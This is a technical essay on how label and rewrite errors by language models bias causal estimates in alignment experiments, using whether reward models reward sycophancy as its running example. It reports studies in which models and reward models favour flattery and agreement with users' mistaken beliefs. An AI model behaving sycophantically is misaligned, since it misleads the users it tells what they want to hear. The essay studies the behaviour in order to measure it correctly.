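# Measurement error when language models label or write the treatments in alignment experiments, and how to correct it

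## How a language model comes to define the treatment

A reward model is a program that scores a response to a prompt, and the score is meant to measure how good the response is. Developers train it on human raters' choices between two responses to the same prompt, so that a larger gap between the two scores goes with a higher chance that raters prefer the higher-scoring response. They then train a language model against those scores, so whatever earns a high score tends to become more common in what the model writes. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems behave as intended, therefore run experiments on which attributes of a text raise its score. They also test how an attribute changes what a language model or a human reader does next.

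All of these experiments need a way to tell which texts have the attribute. Labelling thousands of texts by hand is expensive, so researchers usually have a second language model label or write the texts. Its mistakes are a form of measurement error, the gap between a recorded value and the true one, and they carry over into the estimated effect.

Published studies differ on whether reward models score a response higher because it flatters the user. Most research on this question calls the behavior sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write plain and flattering answers to 100 opinionated questions. Four reward models preferred the flattering version about as often as people did, roughly half the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia,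 2026) counted agreement with a user's mistaken belief, with or without praise. On 30 to 40% of its prompts, responses that agreed with the user received higher rewards on average than responses that corrected the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses an even narrower test, keeping only the questions that the reward model gets right when the user suggests no answer.

The definition matters just as much in the human choices that reward models learn from. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two responses than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in a third. These figures include agreement with users who were right, which is hardly flattery. The three gaps were 14.5, 14.2 and 4.1 points for valid factual claims,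 and 3.4, 23.4 and −2.3 points for invalid moral or interpersonal claims. So a researcher who stops counting warranted agreement may see the apparent preference for flattery shrink, grow or change sign, depending on the dataset. The two groups of claims also differ in subject, which may explain part of this.

Two language models can apply the same definition differently. Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, gave the same answers and grading prompts to three models, and the measured rate of sycophancy varied by up to 45 points between judges in the least certain conditions. Hedged answers caused particular trouble. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, had each of three models score responses on a list of attributes and also rank them, then estimated how much each attribute contributed to the ranking. The weight on sycophancy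 was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. We cannot tell from the weights alone whether the models have different preferences or recognise different things as sycophancy.

### Treatment, outcome and confounding

Such experiments use the vocabulary of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what would happen if something were changed. The treatment is having the attribute, so A = 1 for a text that has it and A = 0 for one that lacks it. The outcome, Y, is whatever the attribute may affect, such as the reward score.

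Each text has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the score it would get with the attribute, and Y(0) is the score it would get without it, with everything else equal. For a question about the benefits of exercise, Bharadwaj and colleagues contrast a plain answer that begins "Exercise provides multiple health benefits" with a flattering one that begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" If the two answers differed only in flattery, the difference between their scores would be the effect of flattery on that text's score. The average of Y(1) − Y(0) over all texts is the average treatment effect, or ATE.

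Ordinary data contain only one version of each text, so one of its two potential outcomes is always missing. The simplest workaround is a difference in means, which is the average score of the texts with the attribute minus the average score of the texts without it. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can mislead even with unlimited data. Suppose the most negative film reviews in a collection also have the most typos. The difference in means between positive and negative reviews then includes the effect of typos on the score, so a reward model that ignores sentiment may appear to reward positive sentiment. This problem is called confounding, and it occurs when something else varies along with the treatment and also affects the outcome. Random assignment removes confounding because it makes texts with and without the attribute alike on average in every other respect.

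But random assignment of the true attribute does not correct wrong labels. Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2018), in *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference*, were early to treat this as a separate problem. They pointed out that even an analyst who has adjusted for every confounder cannot treat a classifier's output as the truth.

### Three pipelines

In the simplest arrangement, a model labels existing texts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model read responses from the three datasets and place each on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation of the user's claim. Nobody alters the texts, so they stay natural, but confounding remains because agreeable responses may also differ from the rest in length, tone or accuracy.

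In a second pipeline, a model called the rewriter produces the missing version of each text. Reber and colleagues used instructions such as "Rewrite this response to express negative sentiment and change nothing else." The comparison is between two versions of one text, so the topic and most of the content stay the same. The wording of the instruction defines the treatment. Reber and colleagues note that an instruction to be "more helpful" yields different rewrites from one that also asks for additional relevant information. Flattery is at least as hard to define. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) describes sycophancy as a composite that is easy to confuse with politeness, overt flattery or plain positive sentiment, and a rewriter asked for one of these may well produce several.

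Researchers can also instruct a model to generate new texts with the attribute, and then use a classifier to check that it did. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did this to study effects on human behavior. Their 1,500 participants faced decisions such as how to invest or how much to give away, and stated which way they leaned. For each decision, participants were randomly assigned to no chat, an ordinary chatbot or a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic. A language model then rated the transcripts. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it, and the gap rose to 59 points for the chatbot with the extra instructions. Talking to the ordinary chatbot made the choices of participants with opposite leanings more similar, and the added sycophancy weakened this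 effect.

### Three faults

The language model in these pipelines can go wrong in three ways, and a remedy for one is often useless against another.

A language model may label a flattering text as plain or a plain text as flattering. Sometimes the text does not contain enough information to determine the right label. Gaebler and colleagues argue that no one can reliably judge sycophancy from a response in isolation, because agreement may reflect a sincere assessment. Their grader compares the response with new responses to a modified prompt, such as one without the user's opinion, and scores whether the substance changes.

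A model asked to rewrite a text may fail to change the attribute, and a model instructed to generate text with a given attribute may fail to produce it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated 3,298 user messages, assigning each a tactic such as flattery, hostility or emotional pressure. They then showed a sample of 210 to two other models without revealing the assigned tactic. Both models detected it in 75.7% of these messages, but both labeled it the dominant tactic in only 23.3%. An analyst who treated the assignments as accurate labels would therefore include many messages in which the intended tactic was weak or absent.

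Finally, the rewrite may also change things it was not meant to, which are called off-target changes. Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that start with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether a review starts with a vowel. GPT-4o corrected the spelling as well. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, although the first letter should not affect the reward model's score. When a second rewrite restored the initial vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. This is why the double rewrite compares two texts that have both passed through the rewriter. The problem can be worse in instructed generation, which has no original text to preserve. Shapira and colleagues told a model to support the user's view in one condition and to put factual accuracy first in the other. They warn that part of the resulting reward gap may come from the encouraging style of the agreeing responses, since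 they did not control for length or intensity of sentiment.

Checking whether each text flatters will catch wrong labels and failed rewrites, but not corrected spelling. The faults can also compound. For example, if a flattering original is labeled "plain", the rewriter is instructed to add flattery to it, and the analyst ends up comparing two flattering texts.

### Error rates and the running example

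An invented dataset of 10,000 responses, 2,000 of which flatter the user, illustrates the remaining terms. Flattery is as good as randomly assigned, so there is no confounding. The mean reward is 2.0 with flattery and 1.0 without it, so the true effect is 1.0. The analyst does not know which responses flatter and relies on a classifier that misses 30% of the flattering responses and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

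| | Flatters | Does not flatter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,400 correct flags | 400 false positives | 1,800 |
| Unflagged | 600 misses | 7,600 correct non-flags | 8,200 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

The miss rate and the false-positive rate each divide by a column total. The miss rate is the share of flattering responses that the classifier does not flag, 600 / 2,000 = 30%. The false-positive rate is the share of other responses that it flags, 400 / 8,000 = 5%. With L = 1 for a flagged text and L = 0 for an unflagged one, the miss rate is Pr(L = 0 | A = 1) and the false-positive rate is Pr(L = 1 | A = 0).

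Error rates calculated along a row differ from those calculated down a column. Of the 1,800 flagged responses, 400 do not flatter, so 22% of the flags are wrong even though the false-positive rate is only 5%. The share is this high because plain responses outnumber flattering ones four to one. If half of the 10,000 responses flattered and the classifier kept the same column rates, it would produce 3,500 correct flags and 250 false ones, so under 7% of its flags would be wrong. It is worth checking whether a formula uses row or column rates. Wood-Doughty and colleagues, for example, define their two error terms by row, as the chance that the truth differs from a given label.

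Published validations tend to report precision (the share of flags that are correct), recall (one minus the miss rate) and accuracy (the share of all labels that are correct), and often don't state the miss rate or false-positive rate directly. For the invented classifier, precision is 78%, recall is 70% and accuracy is 90%. *PersistBench* (2026) reports that a sycophancy judge reached 83.33% precision, 80.65% recall and 78% accuracy against 50 human labels. Those figures imply 25 correct flags, 5 false positives, 6 misses and 14 correct non-flags, which give a miss rate of 19% and a false-positive rate of 26%. The false-positive rate is a rough estimate because it is based on only 19 responses.

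The "true" columns are less certain in practice than in an invented example. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), the true label was the majority vote of three human annotators. A language model matched that vote on 81.5% of 300 responses, but the annotators agreed with one another only 75.2% of the time.

The effect of labeling error depends on which texts are mislabeled as well as how many. Error is nondifferential when it is unrelated to the outcome once the true attribute is known: Pr(L = 1 | A, Y) = Pr(L = 1 | A). The error in the running example is nondifferential at first. The classifier misses 30% of the flattering responses regardless of their reward, so the 600 misses have an average reward of 2.0, like the 1,400 correct flags, and the 400 false positives average 1.0, like the other plain responses. Nondifferential error biases a simple difference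 in means toward zero.

Error is differential when it is related to the outcome among texts with the same true attribute. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) found this kind of error in a widely used toxicity classifier. The classifier was 92% accurate on 448,000 online comments, but it disproportionately mislabeled comments as toxic when they disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity. If toxicity is the treatment and this disclosure is the outcome, the label errors are therefore related to the outcome and can bias the estimate in either direction.

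Response length could plausibly cause the same problem in reward-model studies. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), language-model judges tended to give longer responses higher sycophancy scores, with a rank correlation of 0.18 overall and 0.55 where the user appealed to authority. The judges may have been responding to length itself, or longer responses may have contained more flattery. The data could not separate these explanations, and for one category of prompts the correlation was negative. If the judges do mistake length for flattery, and the reward model also favors length, the false positives will be mostly long responses with high rewards, and the difference in means will include an effect of length that is wrongly attributed to flattery. The two-by-two table could still have the same counts as before, because it contains no outcomes.

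## Choosing which effect to estimate

The running example assumes that 2,000 of the 10,000 responses flatter the user. In real data, that number, the miss rate and the false-positive rate all depend on how the analyst defines flattery.

Suppose an analyst tells a rewriter to add flattery to a plain response and change nothing else. The rewriter puts "Great question!" at the start and also corrects a spelling mistake. The analyst could use the change in reward to estimate any of four effects:

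- The effect of the instruction, whatever the rewriter does with it. Even a rewrite that came back unchanged would count toward this effect.
- The effect of flattery as a written rule defines it. If the rule counts any praise of the user or the question, the rewrite worked, and the corrected spelling is an off-target change.
- The effect of flattery as readers perceive it. If readers take "Great question!" for a stock phrase, the rewrite failed.
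- The effect of everything this rewriter changes when it gets this instruction. The corrected spelling is then part of the treatment.

A study's estimand is the effect it sets out to estimate. Whether a label or a rewrite is wrong depends on the estimand. Suppose a written rule counts the 2,000 responses as flattering, but readers perceive flattery in only 1,500 of them and in none of the other 8,000. The classifier flags 1,300 of those 1,500, 100 of the 500 that only the rule counts, and the same 400 plain responses as before. Judged by the rule, it misses 600 of 2,000 flattering responses (30%) and wrongly flags 400 of the other 8,000 (5%). Judged by readers' perception, the same labels miss 200 of 1,500 (13%) and wrongly flag 500 of 8,500 (6%).

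### Intent, perception and written rules

*Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (Pryzant, Card and colleagues, 2020) separates the effect of what a writer intends from the effect of what a reader perceives. One of its questions is whether polite complaints get faster responses. The effect of intent is what would happen if someone told the writers to be polite. This effect is clearly defined, since someone could run that experiment, but ordinary data do not show it directly because polite writers may also differ in topic or brevity, and nobody records everything a writer meant to convey. The effect of perception is what would happen if the person handling the complaint saw it as polite, with everything else that person took from the text held fixed. This is easier to estimate because the analyst has the same text that the reader responded to.

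Pryzant and colleagues prove that the two effects are equal under three conditions. First, the text must capture everything that confounds the comparison. Second, among complaints with any given mix of other qualities, some must come across as polite and some must not. Third, readers must perceive politeness exactly when the writer intended it.

That last condition is reasonable for the product reviews in their main test, because the writers also gave star ratings. It is harder to defend for style. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), researchers prompted chatbots to vary in attitude, authority and reasoning. People often recognised the intended attitude and reasoning but misidentified authority in some combinations. The conditions with poor recognition also had distinct patterns in the main results. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) reports a smaller check in which a language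 model rewrote 13 utterances from a game using each of four politeness strategies. Researchers who could not see the requested strategy disagreed about some of the rewrites. Four disagreements were over whether a rewrite built rapport or softened the request, which are separate strategies in that study.

A classifier's label is a different quantity, and it may match neither intent nor perception. Pryzant and colleagues used a classifier to score the politeness of complaints to a US financial regulator, and kept only the complaints that scored in the top and bottom quarters. Their estimates of how much politeness raised the chance of a response within 15 days ranged from 3% to 10%, depending on the method of adjustment. These estimates compare clearly polite complaints with clearly impolite ones, so they don't measure the effect of making an average complaint slightly politer.

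Defining the treatment by a written rule avoids questions about anyone's state of mind. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, assume in their main analysis that the text alone determines the treatment. They reanalysed an experiment in which people rated biographies of political candidates, and counted a biography as having a military background if it contained "military," "veteran" or "army." One biography describes a lawyer who "served for a time in the United States Army in 1864." It counts as having a military background under the rule, though readers might well disagree about whether it should.

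To estimate the effect of what readers perceive, Imai and Nakamura suggest instead using the attribute in the text as an instrument, meaning something that shifts readers' perception and affects the outcome only through it. In the simplest case, the estimate is the attribute's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on perception. Suppose that adding flattery, as the rule defines it, raises users' ratings of a response by 0.3 on average and raises the share of readers who perceive flattery from 10% to 60%. The estimated effect of perceived flattery is then 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. This estimate applies only to readers who would perceive flattery if it were present but not otherwise.

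This calculation assumes that adding flattery never makes a reader less likely to perceive it, which seems safe. It also assumes that flattery has no effect on readers who don't notice it. Imai and Nakamura concede that the second assumption can fail, and it looks especially doubtful for flattery, which may work best when nobody notices it. If unnoticed flattery also raises ratings, 0.6 is too high. In practice, asking readers about flattery before they rate a response draws their attention to it, so researchers may have to ask afterwards.

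A reward model outputs a score without showing what it detected. In reward-model studies, "perceived flattery" therefore has to mean flattery that human readers perceive, and defining flattery by a written rule is often more practical.

### One attribute, many versions

Even under a written rule, a response can flatter someone by complimenting the question, praising the user's judgment or admiring the user's writing, and each may change the reward by a different amount. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *Compared to What?* for a patient's gender, which a researcher can change by swapping the pronouns or by editing a line that states the gender. They argue that every such edit is a compound treatment because it combines the attribute with a particular wording.

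Their argument draws on work by Miguel Hernán and Tyler VanderWeele on treatments that come in several versions. The notation Y(1) assumes that each text has a single score "with flattery." If different kinds of flattery would give the same text different scores, then neither Y(1) nor the effect is a single number. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the medical example of "starting breastfeeding," which can mean a few weeks or several months, with or without other food, and so need not lead to one particular infant weight at three months. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* points out that versions are harmless if they all have the same effect on the outcome, an assumption epidemiologists call treatment variation irrelevance.

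When the assumption fails, an estimate averages the effects of whichever versions of the treatment the study contains. Suppose 800 of the 2,000 flattering responses compliment the question, which adds 0.4 to the reward, and the other 1,200 praise the user's judgment, which adds 1.4. The average effect is 1.0, as in the running example. If a rewriter instead compliments the question in 90% of its rewrites and praises the user's judgment in the rest, the average effect is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1.4 = 0.5. The two estimates differ by a factor of two, although neither study contains a wrong label or a failed rewrite.

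Yang and colleagues list three responses to this problem, taken from VanderWeele and Hernán. A researcher can define the treatment more narrowly, for example as one opening sentence that praises the user's judgment. This makes the result clearer but less informative about other flattery. A researcher can also try several versions and check whether the effect is stable, or accept an average over versions and establish when that average is meaningful. Yang and colleagues take this last approach, using paraphrases as a baseline, and state that their tests concern the particular wordings they used. For flattery, I would also report how often each version occurs, since two averages are hard to compare without that.

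Changing some attributes of a text requires changing others. Imai and Nakamura give the example of replacing "Mrs." with "Mr." in "Mrs. Park loves her children," which also requires changing "her" to "his." Flattery has a milder form of this problem because adding praise makes a response longer. The analyst estimates a different effect depending on whether they count the extra length as part of the treatment or cut something else to keep the length constant.

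For other texts, the attribute hardly makes sense. Reber and colleagues had a model change the sentiment of a neutral question about whether someone wanted their folded clothes to be "perfectly square." After two rewrites, the question was whether the clothes were "frustratingly square." They therefore used only datasets in which the attribute was consistently well defined. This is sensible, but the estimate then applies only to texts of that kind.

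### When adding and removing flattery differ

Even a single version of flattery can affect some responses more than others. In a variant of the running example, flattery is more common in the types of prompt where it raises the reward most, but within each type it is still as good as randomly assigned.

| Type of prompt | Responses | Flattering | Plain | Effect of flattery on reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
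| Feedback on the user's writing | 3,500 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2.3 |
| Factual question | 6,500 | 500 | 6,000 | 0.3 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | |

The average treatment effect on the treated, or ATT, is the average effect for texts that have the attribute: E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1]. Three quarters of the flattering responses are feedback, so the ATT is 0.75 × 2.3 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 1.8. Removing flattery from the responses that contain it would lower their average reward by 1.8.

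The average treatment effect on the untreated, or ATU, is the average effect for texts that lack the attribute: E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 0]. Only a quarter of the plain responses are feedback, so the ATU is 0.25 × 2.3 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.8. Adding flattery to these responses would raise their average reward by 0.8.

The ATE is the average of the two effects, weighted by each group's share of the texts, which gives 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.0. Reber and colleagues define all three effects for reward models and warn that there is no general reason to expect them to be equal.

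A developer who plans to rewrite the flattering responses in a training set as plain ones needs the ATT, while one who worries that training will spread flattery to responses that now lack it needs the ATU. In this example the ATT is more than twice the ATU, so the second developer would greatly overstate the incentive to flatter by using the ATT.

### Why a regression leans toward the smaller group

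Many analysts would estimate the effect in this table with an ordinary least squares regression of reward on flattery, controlling for the type of prompt. Even with perfect labels and unlimited data, the coefficient on flattery would be 1.6, which is much closer to the ATT of 1.8 than to the ATE of 1.0.

The regression compares flattering and plain responses within each type of prompt, then takes a weighted average of the two differences. Each type's weight is the number of flattering responses times the number of plain ones, divided by their sum. The weights are 857 for feedback and 462 for factual questions, or 65% and 35% of the total, so the coefficient is 0.65 × 2.3 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 1.6. Factual questions make up 65% of the data but get only 35% of the weight, because 500 flattering responses allow a less precise comparison than 1,500 do.

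Słoczyński (2022), in *Interpreting OLS Estimands When Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous*, shows that this pattern is general. Under certain conditions, the coefficient is a weighted average of the ATT and the ATU, and the weight on each group's effect falls as that group's share of the data grows. The rule is especially simple when the probability of treatment, as predicted from the controls, varies equally among treated and untreated units:

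coefficient = (share untreated) × ATT + (share treated) × ATU

The invented data meet this condition, so the formula gives 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.6 again. The ATE uses the same two weights, 0.8 and 0.2, but swaps them.

The choice of effect can change the sign of a result. Słoczyński reanalysed data on a job-training program in which 1.1% of the sample took part. The estimated effect on yearly earnings was $928 for participants and −$6,840 for everyone else, so the average effect across the whole sample (the ATE) was about −$6,750. The regression coefficient was $794, because the regression put 98.3% of the weight on the effect for participants.

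In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) found the same uneven weighting in LinkedIn job postings, a setting closer to text experiments. Employers listed 13% of the postings as remote, and the regression put 81% of its weight on the pay gap for those jobs. The coefficient was 0.150 on a log scale, compared with an ATT of 0.140 and an ATU of 0.214. Farahat notes that anyone asking whether more jobs should go remote needs the ATU, which the regression understates by almost a third.

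An analyst can avoid the problem by estimating the effect separately for each type of prompt and then averaging the estimates with weights that suit the question. In a regression, the analyst can do this by interacting the treatment with the controls. The problem does not arise if every text has the same chance of treatment, as in the original running example, or if the effect is the same for all texts.

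### What each pipeline estimates by default

None of the three pipelines estimates the effect of perceived flattery unless someone also asks readers what they perceived. The table shows what each pipeline estimates without further correction, and what can go wrong if the analyst wants the effect of flattery as defined by a written rule.

| Pipeline | Effect it estimates by default | Faults that threaten it |
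|---|---|---|
| A model labels existing texts, and the analyst runs a regression with controls | The effect of being flagged, averaged over the versions of flattery in the data and weighted toward the smaller group | Wrong labels; confounding that the controls do not capture |
| A model rewrites existing texts | The effect of everything the rewriter changes: for flagged texts if it removes flattery, for unflagged texts if it adds it | Mislabelled originals; failed rewrites; off-target changes |
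| A model writes new texts under randomly assigned instructions | The effect of the instruction, averaged over the prompts | Texts that do not follow the instruction; other changes the instruction causes; wrong labels and lost randomization if the analyst drops texts that fail a classifier's check |

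## How wrong labels bias the estimated effect

When a model labels existing texts, the analyst can only compare flagged texts with unflagged ones. In the running example, comparing the 2,000 flattering responses with the 8,000 plain ones would give the true effect of 1.0. Comparing the 1,800 flagged responses with the 8,200 unflagged ones gives only about 0.7, even though 90% of the labels are correct and the errors are unrelated to the reward.

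### Two mixtures

The flagged group contains 1,400 flattering responses with an average reward of 2.0 and 400 plain ones with an average of 1.0, so the group's average reward is 1.778. The unflagged group contains 600 flattering responses and 7,600 plain ones, so its average is 1.073. The difference between the two groups is 0.705.

The same arithmetic works for any label. Let μ1 be the average outcome of texts with the attribute and μ0 the average outcome of texts without it. The false discovery rate, or FDR, is the share of flagged texts that lack the attribute. The false omission rate, or FOR, is the share of unflagged texts that have it. If the error is nondifferential, texts with the attribute average μ1 whether or not the classifier flags them, and the others average μ0. The two groups therefore have these averages:

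flagged average = (1 − FDR) × μ1 + FDR × μ0

unflagged average = FOR × μ1 + (1 − FOR) × μ0

Subtracting the second from the first gives the gap that the analyst sees:

labelled gap = (1 − FDR − FOR) × (μ1 − μ0)

Farahat credits this result to the economist Dennis Aigner, who published it in 1973. In the running example, the factor is 1 − 0.222 − 0.073 = 0.705. It cannot exceed 1, so nondifferential error shrinks the gap. The factor is negative only if the miss rate and the false-positive rate add up to more than 100%, which would mean the classifier flags plain texts more often than flattering ones.

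The factor depends on the mix of misses and false positives as well as on accuracy. If all 1,000 of the example classifier's errors were misses, the factor would be 0.89, and if all were false positives, it would be 0.67. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) warns that ignoring label errors can bias results even when accuracy is above 90%.

### Why rare attributes suffer most

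Suppose the classifier keeps its miss rate of 30% and its false-positive rate of 5%, and only the share of flattering responses changes.

| Share of responses that flatter | FDR | FOR | Estimated effect (truth: 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88% | 0.3% | 0.12 |
| 5% | 58% | 2% | 0.41 |
| 20% | 22% | 7% | 0.70 |
| 50% | 7% | 24% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 2% | 56% | 0.42 |

When only 100 of 10,000 responses flatter, the classifier catches 70 of them and wrongly flags 495 others, so most flagged responses don't flatter. If an attribute is very common, the unflagged group is small and consists largely of responses that have the attribute but were missed.

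A validation can therefore make a judge's flags seem more reliable than they are in the data if the attribute was more common in the validation sample. In *PersistBench*, 83% of the judge's flags were correct in a sample where 31 of 50 responses were sycophantic. If the judge's error rates stayed the same in a dataset where 20% of responses were sycophantic, only about 43% of its flags would be correct, and the factor would fall from roughly 0.53 to roughly 0.37.

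Error rates may also be higher for rare classes. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), 86% of the responses were refusals, and the labelling system's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for these was about 98%. For the 3.8% of responses that complied, F1 was only 52% to 58%.

### When errors are related to the outcome

Now suppose the classifier catches blatant flattery but misses tactful flattery, and the reward model scores tactful flattery higher. The 1,400 flattering responses the classifier catches average 1.85, and the 600 it misses average 2.35. All 2,000 together still average 2.0, so the true effect is still 1.0, and the counts in the two-by-two table don't change. But the flagged average falls to 1.661 and the unflagged average rises to 1.099, which leaves a gap of 0.562.

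The formula needs two more terms to cover this case. Let m be the miss rate and f the false-positive rate. Let D1 be the average outcome of caught texts minus that of missed texts, and D0 the average outcome of false positives minus that of plain texts that the classifier correctly left unflagged. Caught texts make up a share 1 − m of all texts with the attribute, so their average must be μ1 + m × D1, and the average of missed texts must be μ1 − (1 − m) × D1. By the same reasoning, false positives average μ0 + (1 − f) × D0, and correctly unflagged texts average μ0 − f × D0. Putting these four averages into the two mixtures and subtracting gives an exact identity, which is Lemma 1 in Farahat:

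labelled gap = (1 − FDR − FOR) × (μ1 − μ0) + K1 × D1 + K0 × D0

K1 = (1 − FDR) × m + FOR × (1 − m)

K0 = FDR × (1 − f) + (1 − FOR) × f

In the example, D1 is −0.5, D0 is zero and K1 is 0.285, so the gap is 0.705 − 0.142 = 0.562.

K1 is close to the 30% miss rate and much larger than 7%, the share of unflagged responses that flatter. Missing high-reward flattery has this effect because it both lowers the average reward of flagged responses and raises the average for unflagged ones. An analyst who looked only at the 7% share would underestimate the bias.

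The extra terms do not depend on the true effect, so they remain even when the true effect is zero. Suppose flattering and plain responses both average 1.0, but flattery the labeller misses still scores 0.5 higher than flattery it catches. The gap between responses labelled flattering and those labelled plain is then −0.14. The reward model appears to penalise flattery, but the whole apparent effect comes from labelling errors.

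Differential error can also exaggerate an effect. If the classifier mislabels long plain responses as flattery and the reward model scores longer responses higher, D0 is positive. With K0 = 0.257 and false positives that outscore other plain responses by 1.0, the estimate would be 0.26 even if the true effect were zero. If the true effect were 1.0, the estimate would be 0.96, which is close only because two biases almost cancel.

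The sign of the estimated effect flips only if the extra terms outweigh what remains of the true effect. In the running example, responses with missed flattery would have to receive higher rewards than responses with caught flattery, by about 2.5 times the true effect. That is implausible for a large effect but not for a small one. If flattery raised rewards by only 0.1, a difference of 0.25 would be enough to flip the sign.

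Whether misses or false positives bias the estimate more also depends on how the errors relate to the outcome. With nondifferential error, eliminating all false positives from the running example would bring the estimate to 0.93, while eliminating all misses would bring it only to 0.83. With caught flattery at 1.85 and missed flattery at 2.35, eliminating false positives would bring it to only 0.76, and eliminating misses to 0.83. Farahat calculates the ratio of misses to false positives at which both cause equal bias, for an attribute that 3% of texts have and a miss rate of 50%. The ratio is about 33 to 1 if errors are nondifferential, but 1.4 to 1 if missed texts differ from caught ones by half the true effect, in the direction that shrinks the estimate.

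A simulation in *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) shows that an annotator's accuracy is a poor guide to this kind of bias. The true coefficient was 1.0, and an annotator with 85% accuracy and random errors produced an estimate of 0.62. Two annotators with about 94% accuracy, whose errors were concentrated in one arm of the simulated drug trial, produced estimates of 0.37 and 1.43. The annotators labelled the outcome rather than the treatment, so the formulas differ from the ones above, but the reason for the bias is similar.

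Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, split the bias that arises when the model labels the explanatory variable into shrinkage of the estimated effect and a term for errors related to the outcome. When they had several models label financial headlines as good or bad news, changing only the model or the prompt changed the size and even the direction of the estimated relationship with stock returns.

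### Adjusting for confounders

When an analyst controls for a confounder such as the type of prompt, the shrinkage happens separately within each type. In the variant where flattery has a larger effect on feedback than on factual answers, the same miss rate of 30% and false-positive rate of 5% give these results:

| Type of prompt | Share that flatters | FDR | FOR | True effect | Estimated effect |
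|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on the user's writing | 43% | 9% | 19% | 2.3 | 1.66 |
| Factual question | 8% | 46% | 3% | 0.3 | 0.15 |

Flattery is rarer among the factual answers than among the feedback, so wrong labels shrink the estimated effect by half for factual answers and by just over a quarter for feedback. Averaging the two estimates by each type's share of the data gives 0.68, but the true average treatment effect is 1.0.

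An ordinary regression that controls for the type of prompt would give 1.6 with perfect labels and gives 1.01 with these labels. Most of the drop, about 0.47, comes from smaller estimated effects within each type. The other 0.12 comes from false positives making flattery look more common among factual answers than it is, which shifts the regression's weight toward the type with the smaller effect. The result matches the true ATE only by coincidence.

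Wrong labels also bias the coefficients on the controls. Suppose plain responses have an average reward of 1.0 for both types of prompt. Because the labeler misses some flattery, the responses it leaves unflagged average 1.44 for feedback prompts and 1.01 for factual prompts. Feedback prompts then appear to earn higher rewards even without flattery. TeBlunthuis and colleagues point out that nondifferential error is certain to shrink the estimate only in a least-squares regression with one explanatory variable. With more than one, or in a logistic regression, it can push coefficients away from zero.

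Adjustment can also remove some differential error. Suppose the classifier misses more flattery in responses to feedback prompts, and those responses earn higher rewards in general. Missed flattery will then have higher rewards than caught flattery across the whole dataset. If the errors are unrelated to the reward within each type of prompt, as they may be, controlling for type eliminates the extra terms. Controlling for length could help in the same way if long responses are both harder to label and better rewarded, but it would also change the estimand.

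### A measured case: remote jobs and pay

Farahat's study of job postings measures these biases in the most detail. It involves no reward model, but its structure is the same. A language model labels a text, and an analyst regresses an outcome on that label, using it as the treatment.

The data are 35,618 US job postings from LinkedIn that state a salary. Qwen-2.5, a language model with 7 billion parameters, read each title and description, but not the salary field, and judged whether the job was fully remote. The outcome is the logarithm of the salary, so a gap of 0.15 means that remote jobs pay about 16% more. Farahat sorted the postings into ten groups using industry, experience level and work type, and compared pay within groups. Reading these pay gaps as effects of remote work requires assuming that remote and other jobs in the same group don't differ in anything else that affects pay.

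Employers had marked 4,787 postings as remote, which gave Farahat a benchmark. The model missed 2,637 of these, or 55%. Within the same group, the missed remote jobs paid about 8% more than those the model caught. Posting length seems to explain much of this pay difference. The model missed 45% of remote jobs among the shortest fifth of postings and 63% among the longest fifth, and the longest postings were for better-paid jobs. It tended to catch postings that announced remote work near the top and to miss those that mentioned it once in a long description.

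The estimated pay gap was 0.086 with the model's labels and 0.150 with the employers' own markings. Farahat then altered the labels to find out which errors caused the difference.

| Treatment variable | Estimated pay gap |
|---|---|
| Employers' markings | 0.150 |
| Model's labels | 0.086 |
| Model's labels without the false positives | 0.077 |
| Model's labels without the misses | 0.153 |
| Same number of misses in each group, chosen at random | 0.128 |

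Eliminating the misses removed the bias, while eliminating the false positives made it slightly worse. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose the missed jobs at random, about two thirds of the bias disappeared. So most of the bias came from which jobs the model missed, and the rest came mainly from how many it missed.

The identity shows how this happened within each group. In the group where remote jobs were rarest, the true gap was 0.417. Mixing alone would have reduced it to 0.251. The higher pay of the missed jobs lowered it by another 0.139, and the higher pay of the false positives added back 0.029, leaving a labelled gap of 0.141. In the group where remote jobs were most common, the true gap was 0.050, and the labels reversed its sign, giving a gap of −0.036.

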